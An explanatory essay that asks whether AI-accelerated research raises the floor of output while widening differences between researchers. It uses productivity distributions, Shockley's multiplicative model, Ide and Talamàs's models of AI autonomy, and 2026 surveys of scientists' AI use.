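# Does AI-accelerated research raise the floor of output while increasing differentiation between researchers?

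## What does the claim say, and how unequal is research output already?

In AI-accelerated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of the work that scientists used to do themselves, including searching the literature, writing code, running experiments, analysing data and drafting the paper. One prediction is that AI raises the floor of research output and also increases the differences between researchers. The floor is the quantity and quality of output that a minimally competent researcher can reach with the tools available at the time. The differences increase if the strongest researchers pull further ahead of typical ones.

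AI could raise the floor without increasing the differences between researchers, or increase the differences without raising the floor. If a tool writes flawless analysis code and does nothing else, a beginner who codes badly gets far more done with it and an expert who already codes well barely gains, so the floor rises and the differences shrink. If only people with deep knowledge of the field can get anything useful out of a tool, experts speed up while beginners stay where they were, so the differences grow and the floor stays the same.

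### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose a typical researcher produces 1 unit of good work a year and a top researcher produces 10. For simplicity, the typical researcher's output is also the floor. If AI tools raise typical output to 4 and top output to 20, the floor quadruples. The absolute gap (top output minus typical output) grows from 9 to 16, but the relative gap (top output divided by typical output) halves from 10 to 5.

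AI therefore made these two researchers more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. A funder with one grant to give may care about the absolute gap, which is how much more work the grant would produce if it went to the stronger researcher. An economist who compares percentage gains will see the relative gap narrow. Another possible measure is the top researchers' share of all output. In a field of ninety-nine typical researchers and one top researcher, that share falls from about 9% to about 5% in this example, even though the top researcher's lead over a typical colleague grows from 9 units to 16.

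A change has a levelling effect if it helps weaker performers proportionally more, which shrinks the relative gap, and a widening effect if it helps stronger performers proportionally more, which increases that gap. In the example, AI had a levelling effect even though the absolute gap grew.

Suppose a typical researcher's output is *t* and a top researcher's is *T*, and AI multiplies the first by *a* and the second by *b*. The relative gap shrinks when *a* is larger than *b*. The absolute gap grows when the top researcher adds more units of output than the typical one, that is, when (*b* − 1)*T* is larger than (*a* − 1)*t*. If *T* is ten times *t*, the top researcher needs only a tenth of the typical researcher's percentage gain to keep the absolute gap from shrinking. So the more unequal a field is at the start, the more easily AI can narrow the relative gap while widening the absolute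 one.

### How unequal research was before AI

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual scientists had written. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) reconstructs his method. Lotka counted the entries for 6,891 names under the letters A and B in the 1907–1916 name index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a digest of the chemical literature. He did the same for 1,325 physicists in a historical survey of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, hoping to capture quality as well as volume. In both sets the number of authors with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*², with fitted exponents of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists.

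Under this rule, now known as Lotka's law, a quarter as many authors write two papers as write one, and a ninth as many write three. About 60% of all authors make a single contribution, as Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, restated it. For 1,000 authors the law gives roughly these numbers:

| Papers per author (*n*) | Authors with exactly *n* papers | Papers by those authors together |
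|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 67 | 200 |
| 4 | 38 | 150 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 |

(Bensman and Smolinsky print 250, 111 and 63 authors for two, three and four papers. Those figures take the fractions of all 1,000 authors instead of the 600, and together with the 600 they come to more than 1,000 people.)

The law is least reliable for the most prolific researchers, the group that matters here. Lotka left chemists with more than 30 papers out of his fit because there were too few of them to give stable counts. According to Bensman and Smolinsky, this removed about 17% of the papers, including 346 entries under the name of one Swiss biochemist, Emil Abderhalden. Lotka also credited only the senior author of a joint paper, and he found his exponents by fitting a straight line to logarithms, a method that statisticians now distrust. Extending the 1/*n*² rule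 from 30 papers to 346 raises the share of all papers written by the most prolific tenth of authors from about 44% to about 63%. Coile found that the law does not hold in the humanities.

*Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) gives a firmer, modern baseline. It followed about 152,000 scientists in Poland from 1992 to 2021, before generative AI tools came into wide use. It ranked scientists within each discipline by number of papers, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals. In the last six years of the data, the top tenth had their names on 45.5% of publications. Their share was between 43.8% and 46.6% in every period over the thirty years. In computer science, the discipline closest to AI research, the share was almost exactly average.

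The same two researchers later gave prestige much more weight. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) weights each paper by its journal's percentile rank raised to the power 2.5, so a paper in a journal at the 90th percentile counts over four times as much as one at the 50th. On that scale, the top tenth of researchers produce between about a third and more than half of the output, depending on the discipline. Nearly all of the difference between top performers and everyone else is at the top of the journal ranking, and the two groups look much alike in the lower half.

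Citations are more concentrated than papers. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, collected Google Scholar profiles for eight universities in September 2026. At Princeton, the top tenth of scientists held 68.8% of the citations and the bottom half held 2.6%. They excluded anyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from everyone else's total. They also grouped people late in their careers with people near the beginning, so part of the inequality is due to age.

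*How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd's review of the evidence on performance across many occupations, gives figures at the other extreme. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% produced only 4.0% of papers. The equivalent figure for cooks and workers in comparable jobs was only slightly lower, at 3.7%. The scientists' figure is low largely because many authors publish once or twice and then leave science, and a sample of long careers excludes them.

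| Who, and what the study counted | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Polish scientists, 2016–2021: papers | 10.8% | 45.5% |
| Polish computer scientists, 2016–2021: papers | 12.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientists with long careers: papers | 4.0% | – |
| Scientists with long careers: citations | about 7% | – |
| Cambridge scientists: citations beyond the first 500 | 19.7% | 65.5% |
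| Princeton scientists: citations beyond the first 500 | 20.9% | 68.8% |

All of these distributions are heavy-tailed to some degree, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. Daniel and Todd advise asking how heavy the tail is, and the table supports this approach. The table also gives a rough idea of the relative gap. In the Polish data, the average scientist in the top tenth has about 7.5 times as many papers as the average scientist in the other nine tenths. For citations at Princeton, the same ratio is about 20. The starting ratio of 10 in the worked example is therefore a reasonable guess.

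### What papers and citations leave out

A 20-to-1 gap in citations doesn't necessarily reflect an equal gap in the work itself. Early success brings reputation, money and better collaborators, which make later success more likely. Sociologists of science call this cumulative advantage. Kwiek and Roszka point out that citations reflect the author's reputation and visibility and the journal's prestige, as well as the article's quality. The Polish figures also give every author full credit for a joint paper, so they don't show how much each person contributed.

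Readers of Daniel and Todd's forum post raised a related objection. One wrote that citations are close to a winner-takes-most market, because people cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Another asked why a funder should pay a large premium for the best person when the runner-up's work is probably not much worse and the best person will use it anyway. Todd replied that heavy tails also arise when output is the product of several factors, such as intelligence and effort, which is close to the physicist William Shockley's explanation for the skew in papers. Both mechanisms can operate at once. The citation figures are best read as an upper range for differences in the work itself, at least among people who have stayed in research.

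A count of papers can serve as a proxy for scientific contribution only while papers take roughly comparable effort across researchers and years. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, argue that AI may undermine this proxy by making publishable text easier to produce for those who use it. A researcher who doubles their paper count with AI may have done twice as much science, or may have reported the same amount in twice as many papers. Lepori and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether the change will amplify or dampen existing disparities.

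### Execution, taste and who does the work

Research involves both execution and taste, and AI may affect them differently. Execution is the work that someone can specify in advance, such as coding, running experiments, analysing data and drafting. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing informative tests, judging results and dropping dead ends. Suppose a scientist wonders why a language model's answers change when the same question is reworded. Deciding that this is worth a month of work takes taste. Building the set of reworded questions and running the model on them is execution. Noticing in the second week that a formatting bug causes the effect, and deciding to stop, also takes taste.

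*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction but calls execution "implementation." *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, further divides taste into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). This division is useful because a system can be good at tactical taste without having been tested on strategic taste.

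How much of the work a person hands over also matters. An AI assistant answers questions, suggests a method or drafts a paragraph, and the person decides what happens next. An autonomous agent carries out multi-step work by itself. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a far-reaching case. Humans specified an area, societal problems that can be studied with open data, in one or two sentences. The agent then wrote candidate questions, chose one, ran the experiments on a laptop, wrote a paper and revised it after an AI review. All five runs finished. The AI reviewer found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the agent then fixed them.

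Many systems fall in between. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an agent that runs robot-navigation experiments by itself but refers each decision about research direction to a stored model of one researcher's taste. This is meant to keep the agent from settling into small refinements of whatever already works best, as agents that only optimize a score tend to do.

By late 2026, agents can do most of the execution in computational research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. Other agents, with at most 45 minutes each on one processor, got 412 of them to run and return a result. The best models also now compete with experts on tactical taste, the skill of choosing and reading experiments on a given problem. Jaffe and Sherburn gave humans and models the same eight machine-learning problems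 and the same AI coder, so that only the choice and reading of experiments differed. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Those problems came ready-made, with quick and checkable feedback, whereas the agents in Kanke's study had to find their own questions. AI judges rated 194 of their 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the source paper in a way that was not obvious. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

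This question has practical consequences for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The field is small and short of senior people who can set an agenda and supervise others, so it has to decide whether to spend its money on many newcomers or on a few proven researchers. In the worked example, which has ninety-nine typical researchers and one top researcher, AI adds 297 units to the typical researchers' combined output and 10 to the top researcher's. If many modest results can add up to one important one, training more people looks like the obvious choice. But if progress depends on a handful of ideas that only the strongest researchers have, the 297 units may be worth less than the 10.

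The standard advice to date tends to favour selecting strong researchers. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that employers in heavy-tailed fields such as research invest heavily in advertising jobs and selecting candidates. It also suggests that moving from the 80th percentile of a field to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. The advice to employers assumes that they can identify strong researchers in advance, which is difficult. It also dates from a time when researchers did nearly all of the work of carrying out their ideas themselves.

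## How can cheaper execution both narrow and widen differences?

Publishing a good paper takes several abilities, and AI now supplies some of them to anyone who uses it. Whether this narrows the differences between researchers depends on how the abilities combine. In 1957 William Shockley suggested that they multiply together.

An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, explains how advantages at each step of research can multiply. Shockley counted papers and patents by staff at Bell Laboratories and many other research institutions. Most people produced little and a few produced a great deal, in a roughly lognormal pattern (the logarithm of output follows a bell curve). To explain this, Shockley described producing a paper as clearing eight hurdles. A person's rate of publishing is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each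 one, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone 50% better than average at every hurdle therefore produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average person.

| Shockley's eight abilities | Does AI perform it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| 1. Thinking of a good problem | Partly: agents propose many questions, but few strong ones |
| 2. Working on it | Yes, in computational research |
| 3. Recognising a worthwhile result | Partly: best on ready-made problems with quick feedback |
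| 4. Deciding when to stop and write up | Mostly: agents take projects through to a draft by themselves |
| 5. Writing adequately | Yes |
| 6. Profiting from criticism | Yes: agents revise papers after a review |
| 7. Determination to submit the paper | Yes: an agent can prepare each submission |
| 8. Persistence in making changes | Yes |

On a generous count, AI handles six of the eight hurdles. The other two, thinking of a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result, take research taste. A stricter count would leave the fourth to people too, since dropping a dead end also takes taste. One reader of the blog post wanted to make it a separate hurdle to see that a promising line of work won't produce results in a reasonable time and give it up.

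Because the abilities multiply, being very bad at one ruins a person's output. AI therefore helps most where someone has a single severe weakness, and that person need not be a weak researcher overall. In a simple example, one researcher is typical at everything and a second is 50% better than typical at everything. A third is three times as good as typical at finding problems and twice as good at recognising results, but has only a fifth of the typical ability to carry out the work. AI then does the other six tasks equally well for all three.

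| Researcher | Output before AI (typical = 1) | Output with AI (typical = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical at everything | 1 | 1 |
| 50% better at everything | 25.6 | 2.25 |
| Lopsided | 1.2 | 6 |

The tool narrows the all-rounder's lead over the typical researcher from about 26 times as much output to a little over twice as much, but it widens the gap between the lopsided researcher and the typical one, taking the lopsided researcher from roughly level to six times as much.

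### Why shared execution shrinks the relative gap

The same reasoning can apply to a whole field of researchers. The calculation below uses Shockley's model to illustrate this, but does not come from his 1957 paper.

If output is the product of *n* factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the factors are independent and the logarithm of each has a variance of one unit. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of log output is *n* units. If AI then sets *k* of the factors to the same level for everyone, those factors no longer contribute any variance, and *n* − *k* units remain.

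When six of the eight factors are equalised, the variance falls from 8 to 2, so the standard deviation halves. Halving a distance on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of the ratio. If a researcher at some high rank used to produce ten times as much as the median researcher, the person at that rank now produces about 3.2 times as much.

| Factors that AI equalises, out of 8 | Standard deviation of log output, compared with before | What a tenfold gap becomes |
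|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 71% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 35% | 2.3 |

AI can narrow the ratio between researchers' outputs while widening the absolute gap. If a typical researcher produces 1 unit and a top researcher produces 10, the gap is 9. After AI equalises six factors, the top researcher produces 3.2 times as much as the typical one. The absolute gap then exceeds 9 if AI has raised typical output more than about fourfold.

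The people at the top also change. In this model, the correlation between a researcher's log output before and after the change is √(2/8), or 0.5. Many people who led the field because they were good at all eight things lose their places to people who are very good at the two that remain, so a publication record from before AI becomes a weaker guide to who will do well with it.

Three things would make the levelling effect smaller than the table implies. An expert who still codes or writes better than the AI can ignore it and keep some of the old advantage. Researchers could already divide the hurdles among themselves, as several readers of the blog post pointed out, so a professor whose students run the experiments gains less from an agent that runs experiments than someone working alone does. Other readers noted that cumulative advantage can produce the same skewed distribution without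 large differences in ability. If it causes most of the skew, equalising abilities won't remove much of it.

### When the remaining abilities count for more

So far, each remaining ability has counted as much as it did before. Suppose instead that a factor *p* now contributes *p*^β to output. If β is 2, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at choosing problems produces 1.5², or 2.25, times as much, rather than 1.5 times.

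Raising a factor to the power β multiplies the variance of its logarithm by β². The remaining variance is then (*n* − *k*)β², and the spread is larger than before AI only if this exceeds *n*, which requires β > √(*n*/(*n* − *k*)). With eight factors, the threshold is about 1.4 if AI equalises four of them, 2 if it equalises six, and about 2.8 if it equalises seven. The more factors AI equalises, the more important the others must become before overall differences grow.

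The threshold also depends on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly. If taste varies more between people than execution does, the threshold falls. For example, if choosing problems and recognising results account for three quarters of the variance in log output, equalising everything else removes only a quarter of it, and β has to exceed only about 1.15. The threshold rises if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others, reaching about 3.5 when every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. There are few measurements of how much each ability contributes to the gap between researchers, so the threshold for a real field could be anywhere in this range.

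Speeding everyone up by the same factor does not raise β. If AI triples everyone's output, researchers who produced 1 and 10 units now produce 3 and 30. The absolute gap grows from 9 to 27, but the relative gap is still tenfold. The relative gap grows only if AI makes good judgement more valuable compared with ordinary judgement.

Cheaper execution could do this by letting each decision affect more work, but only if the work builds on itself. Imagine that AI lets researchers complete two rounds of experiments a year instead of one, and that one researcher's decisions are 50% better than another's. If every round is a separate project, they produce 3 units and 2 units, so the ratio is still 1.5. If the second round builds on the results of the first, the ratio grows from 1.5 after the first round to 2.25 after the second, so β is 2. Long research programmes are probably closer to the second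 case, and collections of unrelated short papers to the first.

Skill at choosing projects also matters more when researchers have more options. Suppose the logarithm of a project's value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One researcher's estimates of project value have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and another's have a correlation of 0.4. If each has only one candidate project, their skill at choosing makes no difference. If each picks the best-looking of ten, the better judge's typical pick is worth about 1.9 times the other's. With a hundred candidates, the ratio is about 2.7. But if execution becomes easy enough for both to run all hundred, neither needs to choose in advance, and their skill at recognising which results are worth anything matters instead.

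Researchers can also spend the hours that AI frees on the tasks it can't do. A model in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, helps show how much this matters. It treats research as a set of complementary tasks, so doing one superbly does not fully make up for doing another slowly. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. As AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, each further improvement adds less to progress, because a growing share of the budget goes to the tasks that people still do.

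Jones assumes that all people are equally able, so the model has no gap between researchers. But its formulas imply that if people become 1% more able at their tasks, progress speeds up by 1% times people's share of the research budget. Suppose AI does three quarters of the tasks, like the six out of eight above, and is *C* times as cost-effective at them as people are. With a bottleneck of moderate strength (Jones's parameter θ set to −1), people's share of the budget is 1/(1 + 3/√*C*). Dividing that share by its starting value of 25% gives β.

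| AI's cost-effectiveness at its tasks, compared with people's | Speed of progress | People's share of the budget | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1× | 25% | 1 |
| 10 times | 4.2× | 51% | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 9.5× | 77% | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 16× | 100% | 4 |

On these assumptions, differences between researchers first shrink and then grow. When AI is only as cost-effective as people, it equalises six abilities without making the other two any more important. By the time it is ten times as cost-effective, β has just passed the threshold of 2. Intuitively, people who divide the year between eight tasks are usually good at some and bad at others, so the differences between them partly average out. This happens less when they spend the whole year on two tasks, because they have less chance to make up for being bad at one. The exact crossing point depends on the value chosen for θ, which nobody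 has measured for research as a whole.

### Which tasks scientists give to AI

Two large studies from autumn 2026 show how far scientists' use of AI matches this division between execution and taste. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

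Scientists also used ChatGPT for the first of Shockley's hurdles. About 68% of them sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. They brought a specific question in about 35% of those messages and asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%. They asked ChatGPT to come up with the research question in only 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose ideas when exploring possible directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves once they were working out a particular question.

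In a survey of 251 participants, scientists estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. They reported larger gains for execution than for ideas. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that they thought research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas about twice as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts these estimates, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. All the participants had signed up for an AI plan, so many were probably enthusiasts.

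Getting ideas from AI could either narrow or widen the differences between researchers. If everyone receives equally good suggestions, AI would also equalise the ability to find problems. But the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warned in the same article that scientists who get ideas from AI may crowd into the same popular topics. Someone with good ideas that the AI doesn't suggest would then stand out more than before. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, said it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

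The other study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. Scientists used general chatbots such as Gemini mainly for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They used specialised models for predictions (such as the structure of a protein), simulations and data within a single field.

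The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. This is consistent with a 1.9-fold speed-up if AI speeds up only about fifteen hours of work a week, which would then take about eight.

The widening effect depends on researchers reinvesting the hours they save in choosing problems and judging results. The reported time saving does not show that they do this. Scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which suggests that some of the extra time goes into more work of a familiar kind. Neither average shows whether strong researchers gain more than weak ones. The studies are better evidence about which of Shockley's factors AI affects than about the size of the gap between researchers.

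### Checking as the new bottleneck

When one stage of research speeds up, work piles up at the next. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed in the Google study said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

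Checking AI output takes up some of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% said having to check or correct answers limited AI's value. OpenAI's message data give some idea of who can do this checking. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

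Slow checking can widen the relative gap between researchers even when AI helps everyone. Suppose an expert and a beginner each need 40 hours to produce an analysis, but the expert can check it in one hour and the beginner needs eight. If AI cuts production to one hour and checking times stay the same, the expert's total falls from 41 hours to 2 and the beginner's from 48 to 9. The beginner used to take about 17% longer than the expert and now takes 4.5 times as long.

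| | Expert's total hours | Beginner's total hours | Relative gap in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 48 | 1.2 |
| AI produces the analysis | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| AI produces it and checks it reliably | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the beginner works more than five times as fast as before, which raises the floor considerably, but the expert works about twenty times as fast. The expert could always check work eight times as fast as the beginner, but this hardly mattered while both spent a week on each analysis. If AI then becomes able to check its own work reliably, the difference disappears. A researcher's lead can therefore grow for as long as people have to do the checking, and then shrink quickly.

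How soon that happens depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be too expensive for many groups.

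A physical bottleneck doesn't favour the expert as checking does, because both researchers must wait for the same cells to grow. If each row of the example included 100 more hours of unavoidable laboratory work, the expert's advantage in speed would be about 5% before AI and 7% after it. The larger differences are then likely to be between people who can get time on equipment and people who can't, and between people who choose well and badly which hypothesis to test from a growing backlog. Much AI research, by contrast, needs only computers, so checking, judgement and the supply of computing power are more likely to slow it down.

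### Small differences in talent, large differences in reward

The economist Sherwin Rosen described another way for gaps to widen in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He wanted to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. His explanation requires that quantity be a poor substitute for quality, so several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding one. It also requires that the best performer can serve a much larger audience at little extra cost, as a singer can by making a recording. Under these conditions, the performer who is slightly better captures most of the market.

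Published research has long met both conditions in part. Suppose two papers answer the same question, one is 5% better, and a thousand readers each have time for only one. If the readers can tell which is better, all thousand will read that one. But a researcher could write only a few papers a year, which left plenty of good problems for everyone else.

AI agents loosen this limit. A leading researcher who can supervise ten projects instead of two can take up more of the most promising problems before anyone else reaches them. Checking then becomes the new limit, because the researcher has five times as many results to judge. How far the limit moves therefore depends on how much an AI can do without supervision. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs distinguish between AI that can work unsupervised and AI that can't in their model of who gains from AI.

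Rosen's argument is about rewards, which can become more unequal even as the work itself becomes more alike. In the example of the two papers, science is only 5% better off for having the better one, but its author gets all the attention. Shockley noticed the opposite mismatch in laboratories, where the best researcher might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much. A manager could therefore get more research per dollar by paying extra to hire the very best researchers. If AI makes researchers' work more equal, those hires become a worse bargain, even if they still collect most of the citations.

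## Does it matter whether AI assists a person or works by itself?

Ide and Talamàs (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that who gains from AI depends largely on how far it can work by itself. The least knowledgeable people gain most if AI can only give advice. If it can also work by itself, the most knowledgeable people gain most, and total output is higher.

### Workers, solvers and the span of control

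The argument builds on a model of organisations that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. Every project involves one problem. Its difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows in advance. Each person has a level of knowledge *z*, also between 0 and 1, and can solve any problem no harder than *z*, so someone with *z* = 0.5 solves half of the problems they meet. Each solved problem produces one unit of output.

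People can work alone or in teams. In a team, workers take on projects and ask a more knowledgeable person, the solver, when they get stuck. Each request takes the solver a fraction *h* of the time a whole project takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Working in a team frees the solver from routine work.

A worker gets stuck on a fraction 1 − *z* of projects, so *n* workers take up *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the solver's time. The solver is fully busy when this equals 1. The number of workers that one solver can support, called the span of control, is therefore:

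*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

If *h* is 0.2, a solver can support 10 workers who each solve half of their problems, or 50 workers who each solve nine tenths. More knowledgeable workers save the solver's time, which lets the solver help with more projects. They don't extend the range of problems the team can solve, because the solver knows everything they know and more.

A small lead in knowledge is therefore worth more when the span is larger. The table compares a solver who can solve 95% of problems with one who can solve 99%.

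| | Output with the 95% solver | Output with the 99% solver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver works alone | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 10 workers who each solve half | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 50 workers who each solve nine tenths | 47.5 | 49.5 | 2 |

The absolute gap grows fiftyfold from the first row to the last, but the better solver's team always produces only 4% more. However, the workers would have produced much of this output on their own. The 50 workers would solve 45 problems without a solver, so the 95% solver adds 2.5 and the 99% solver adds 4.5, or 1.8 times as much. With the ten weaker workers, the two solvers add nearly the same amount, 4.5 and 4.9. If the workers are AI agents, better agents thus widen the relative gap in what the two people contribute, even though the relative gap in their teams' output stays the same.

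### Who gains from advice and who gains from agents

Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns computing power into identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can take on projects or give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. They assume that there is more computing power than people have time to work with, but not enough to pursue every worthwhile project.

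The effects also depend on the AI's level of knowledge. AI is "basic" if its knowledge matches that of someone who would have been a worker before AI, and "advanced" if it matches that of someone who would have been a solver. The table shows what people earn in the model, using the settings from the paper's graphs: *h* is 0.5, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, basic AI's knowledge is 0.425 and advanced AI's is 0.85. Before AI, people with knowledge below about 0.76 are workers and those above it are solvers. Firms compete for people, so pay equals what each person adds to total output.

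| | Least knowledgeable person | Median person | Most knowledgeable person | Top pay divided by median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Basic autonomous AI | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Advanced autonomous AI | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.1 |

Advice from advanced AI greatly narrows the gaps between people, while autonomous AI widens them at both levels of knowledge. Only advanced autonomous AI both raises the floor and widens the gap between the top and the middle.

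Advice helps the least knowledgeable people most because they get stuck a lot, as Balsinde writes in *Introducing AI Agents*, summarising a talk by Talamàs. In the model, the advice is also free because AI agents that can't take on projects would otherwise sit idle. Someone with no knowledge who can consult the advanced AI solves 85% of problems and keeps the whole gain. The most knowledgeable people lose because AI competes with them as an adviser but can't do their routine work. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, calls this outcome the "Great Compression".

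Autonomous agents instead give the most knowledgeable people a cheap supply of workers. Basic agents harm the least knowledgeable people by competing with them for routine work and by drawing the best solvers away to supervise AI, so human workers must turn to less knowledgeable people for help. Advanced agents can also act as solvers for the least knowledgeable people, who then earn more than they did before AI. But they earn only half as much as they would with advice-only AI, because advice is no longer free when the agent giving it could be doing its own project.

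People who know about as much as the AI always lose, because an agent can replace them. With advanced autonomous AI, everyone between about 0.63 and 0.95 earns less than before, according to the December 2024 version of the paper. The counterparts in research would be good but not outstanding supervisors. With basic autonomous AI, only people above about 0.61 gain. (That version prints 0.48, which doesn't fit its own pay formulas.)

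Total output is higher with autonomous AI because all the compute produces something. If AI can only advise, any compute that people don't have time to use is wasted. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also total output.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, moving from chat assistants to agents reverses who benefits most. If advanced AI goes from only giving advice to working by itself, the top person's pay rises from 1.5 to 3.1 times the median. Trials in which chat assistants helped weaker performers most would fit the model but would be a poor guide to the effects of agents. Ide and Talamàs point out that past experiments did not hold autonomy constant, and they propose measuring an AI's "action quotient" as well as its intelligence.

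Most real systems fall somewhere between assisting a person and working alone, and their autonomy doesn't depend only on what the AI can do. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) gives the example of radiology. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in every scan, and demand for radiologists is at a record high. Similarly, if a laboratory requires a researcher to approve each step, even a capable agent works more like an adviser.

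### When the solver has to check everything

In the model, workers always know when they have failed, so the solver sees only the exceptions, but a research agent can return a wrong analysis that looks right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that supervising agents less closely moves the work of verification elsewhere but doesn't remove it, and that a short summary can hide the step where the decisive action happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer that people who reviewed a standard log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

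Suppose the solver must check every result, and each check takes a fraction *c* of the time needed for a whole project. The span of control then falls to 1/(*h*(1 − *z*) + *c*). In the earlier example, an expert needed one hour to check a 40-hour analysis and a beginner needed eight, so *c* is 0.025 for the expert and 0.2 for the beginner. The table keeps *h* at 0.2.

| Share of problems each agent solves | Span if nobody has to check | Expert's span | Beginner's span |
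|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Nine tenths | 50 | 22 | 4.5 |
| All | Unlimited | 40 | 5 |

Checking limits how large the span can get. The expert can supervise 2.4 times as many agents as the beginner when the agents are weak, and eight times as many when they are perfect but still need checking. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) also suggests that better AI need not increase the span steadily. In its model, the best span can shrink at first as the AI that workers use improves, and grow only later.

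*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends that anyone supervising many agents at once give them rules about when to stop and ask a person. Such rules can bring the work closer to the original model, but only if the agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Writing good rules also takes some of the same judgement as checking the results.

### More than one kind of knowledge

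The model ranks everyone, including the AI, on a single scale, but in research an agent may have far more statistical knowledge than its supervisor and still be poor at judging which result matters. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) studies AI that is better than people at one kind of knowledge and worse at another. In that paper, AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person, whose value then depends on how often they can solve them.

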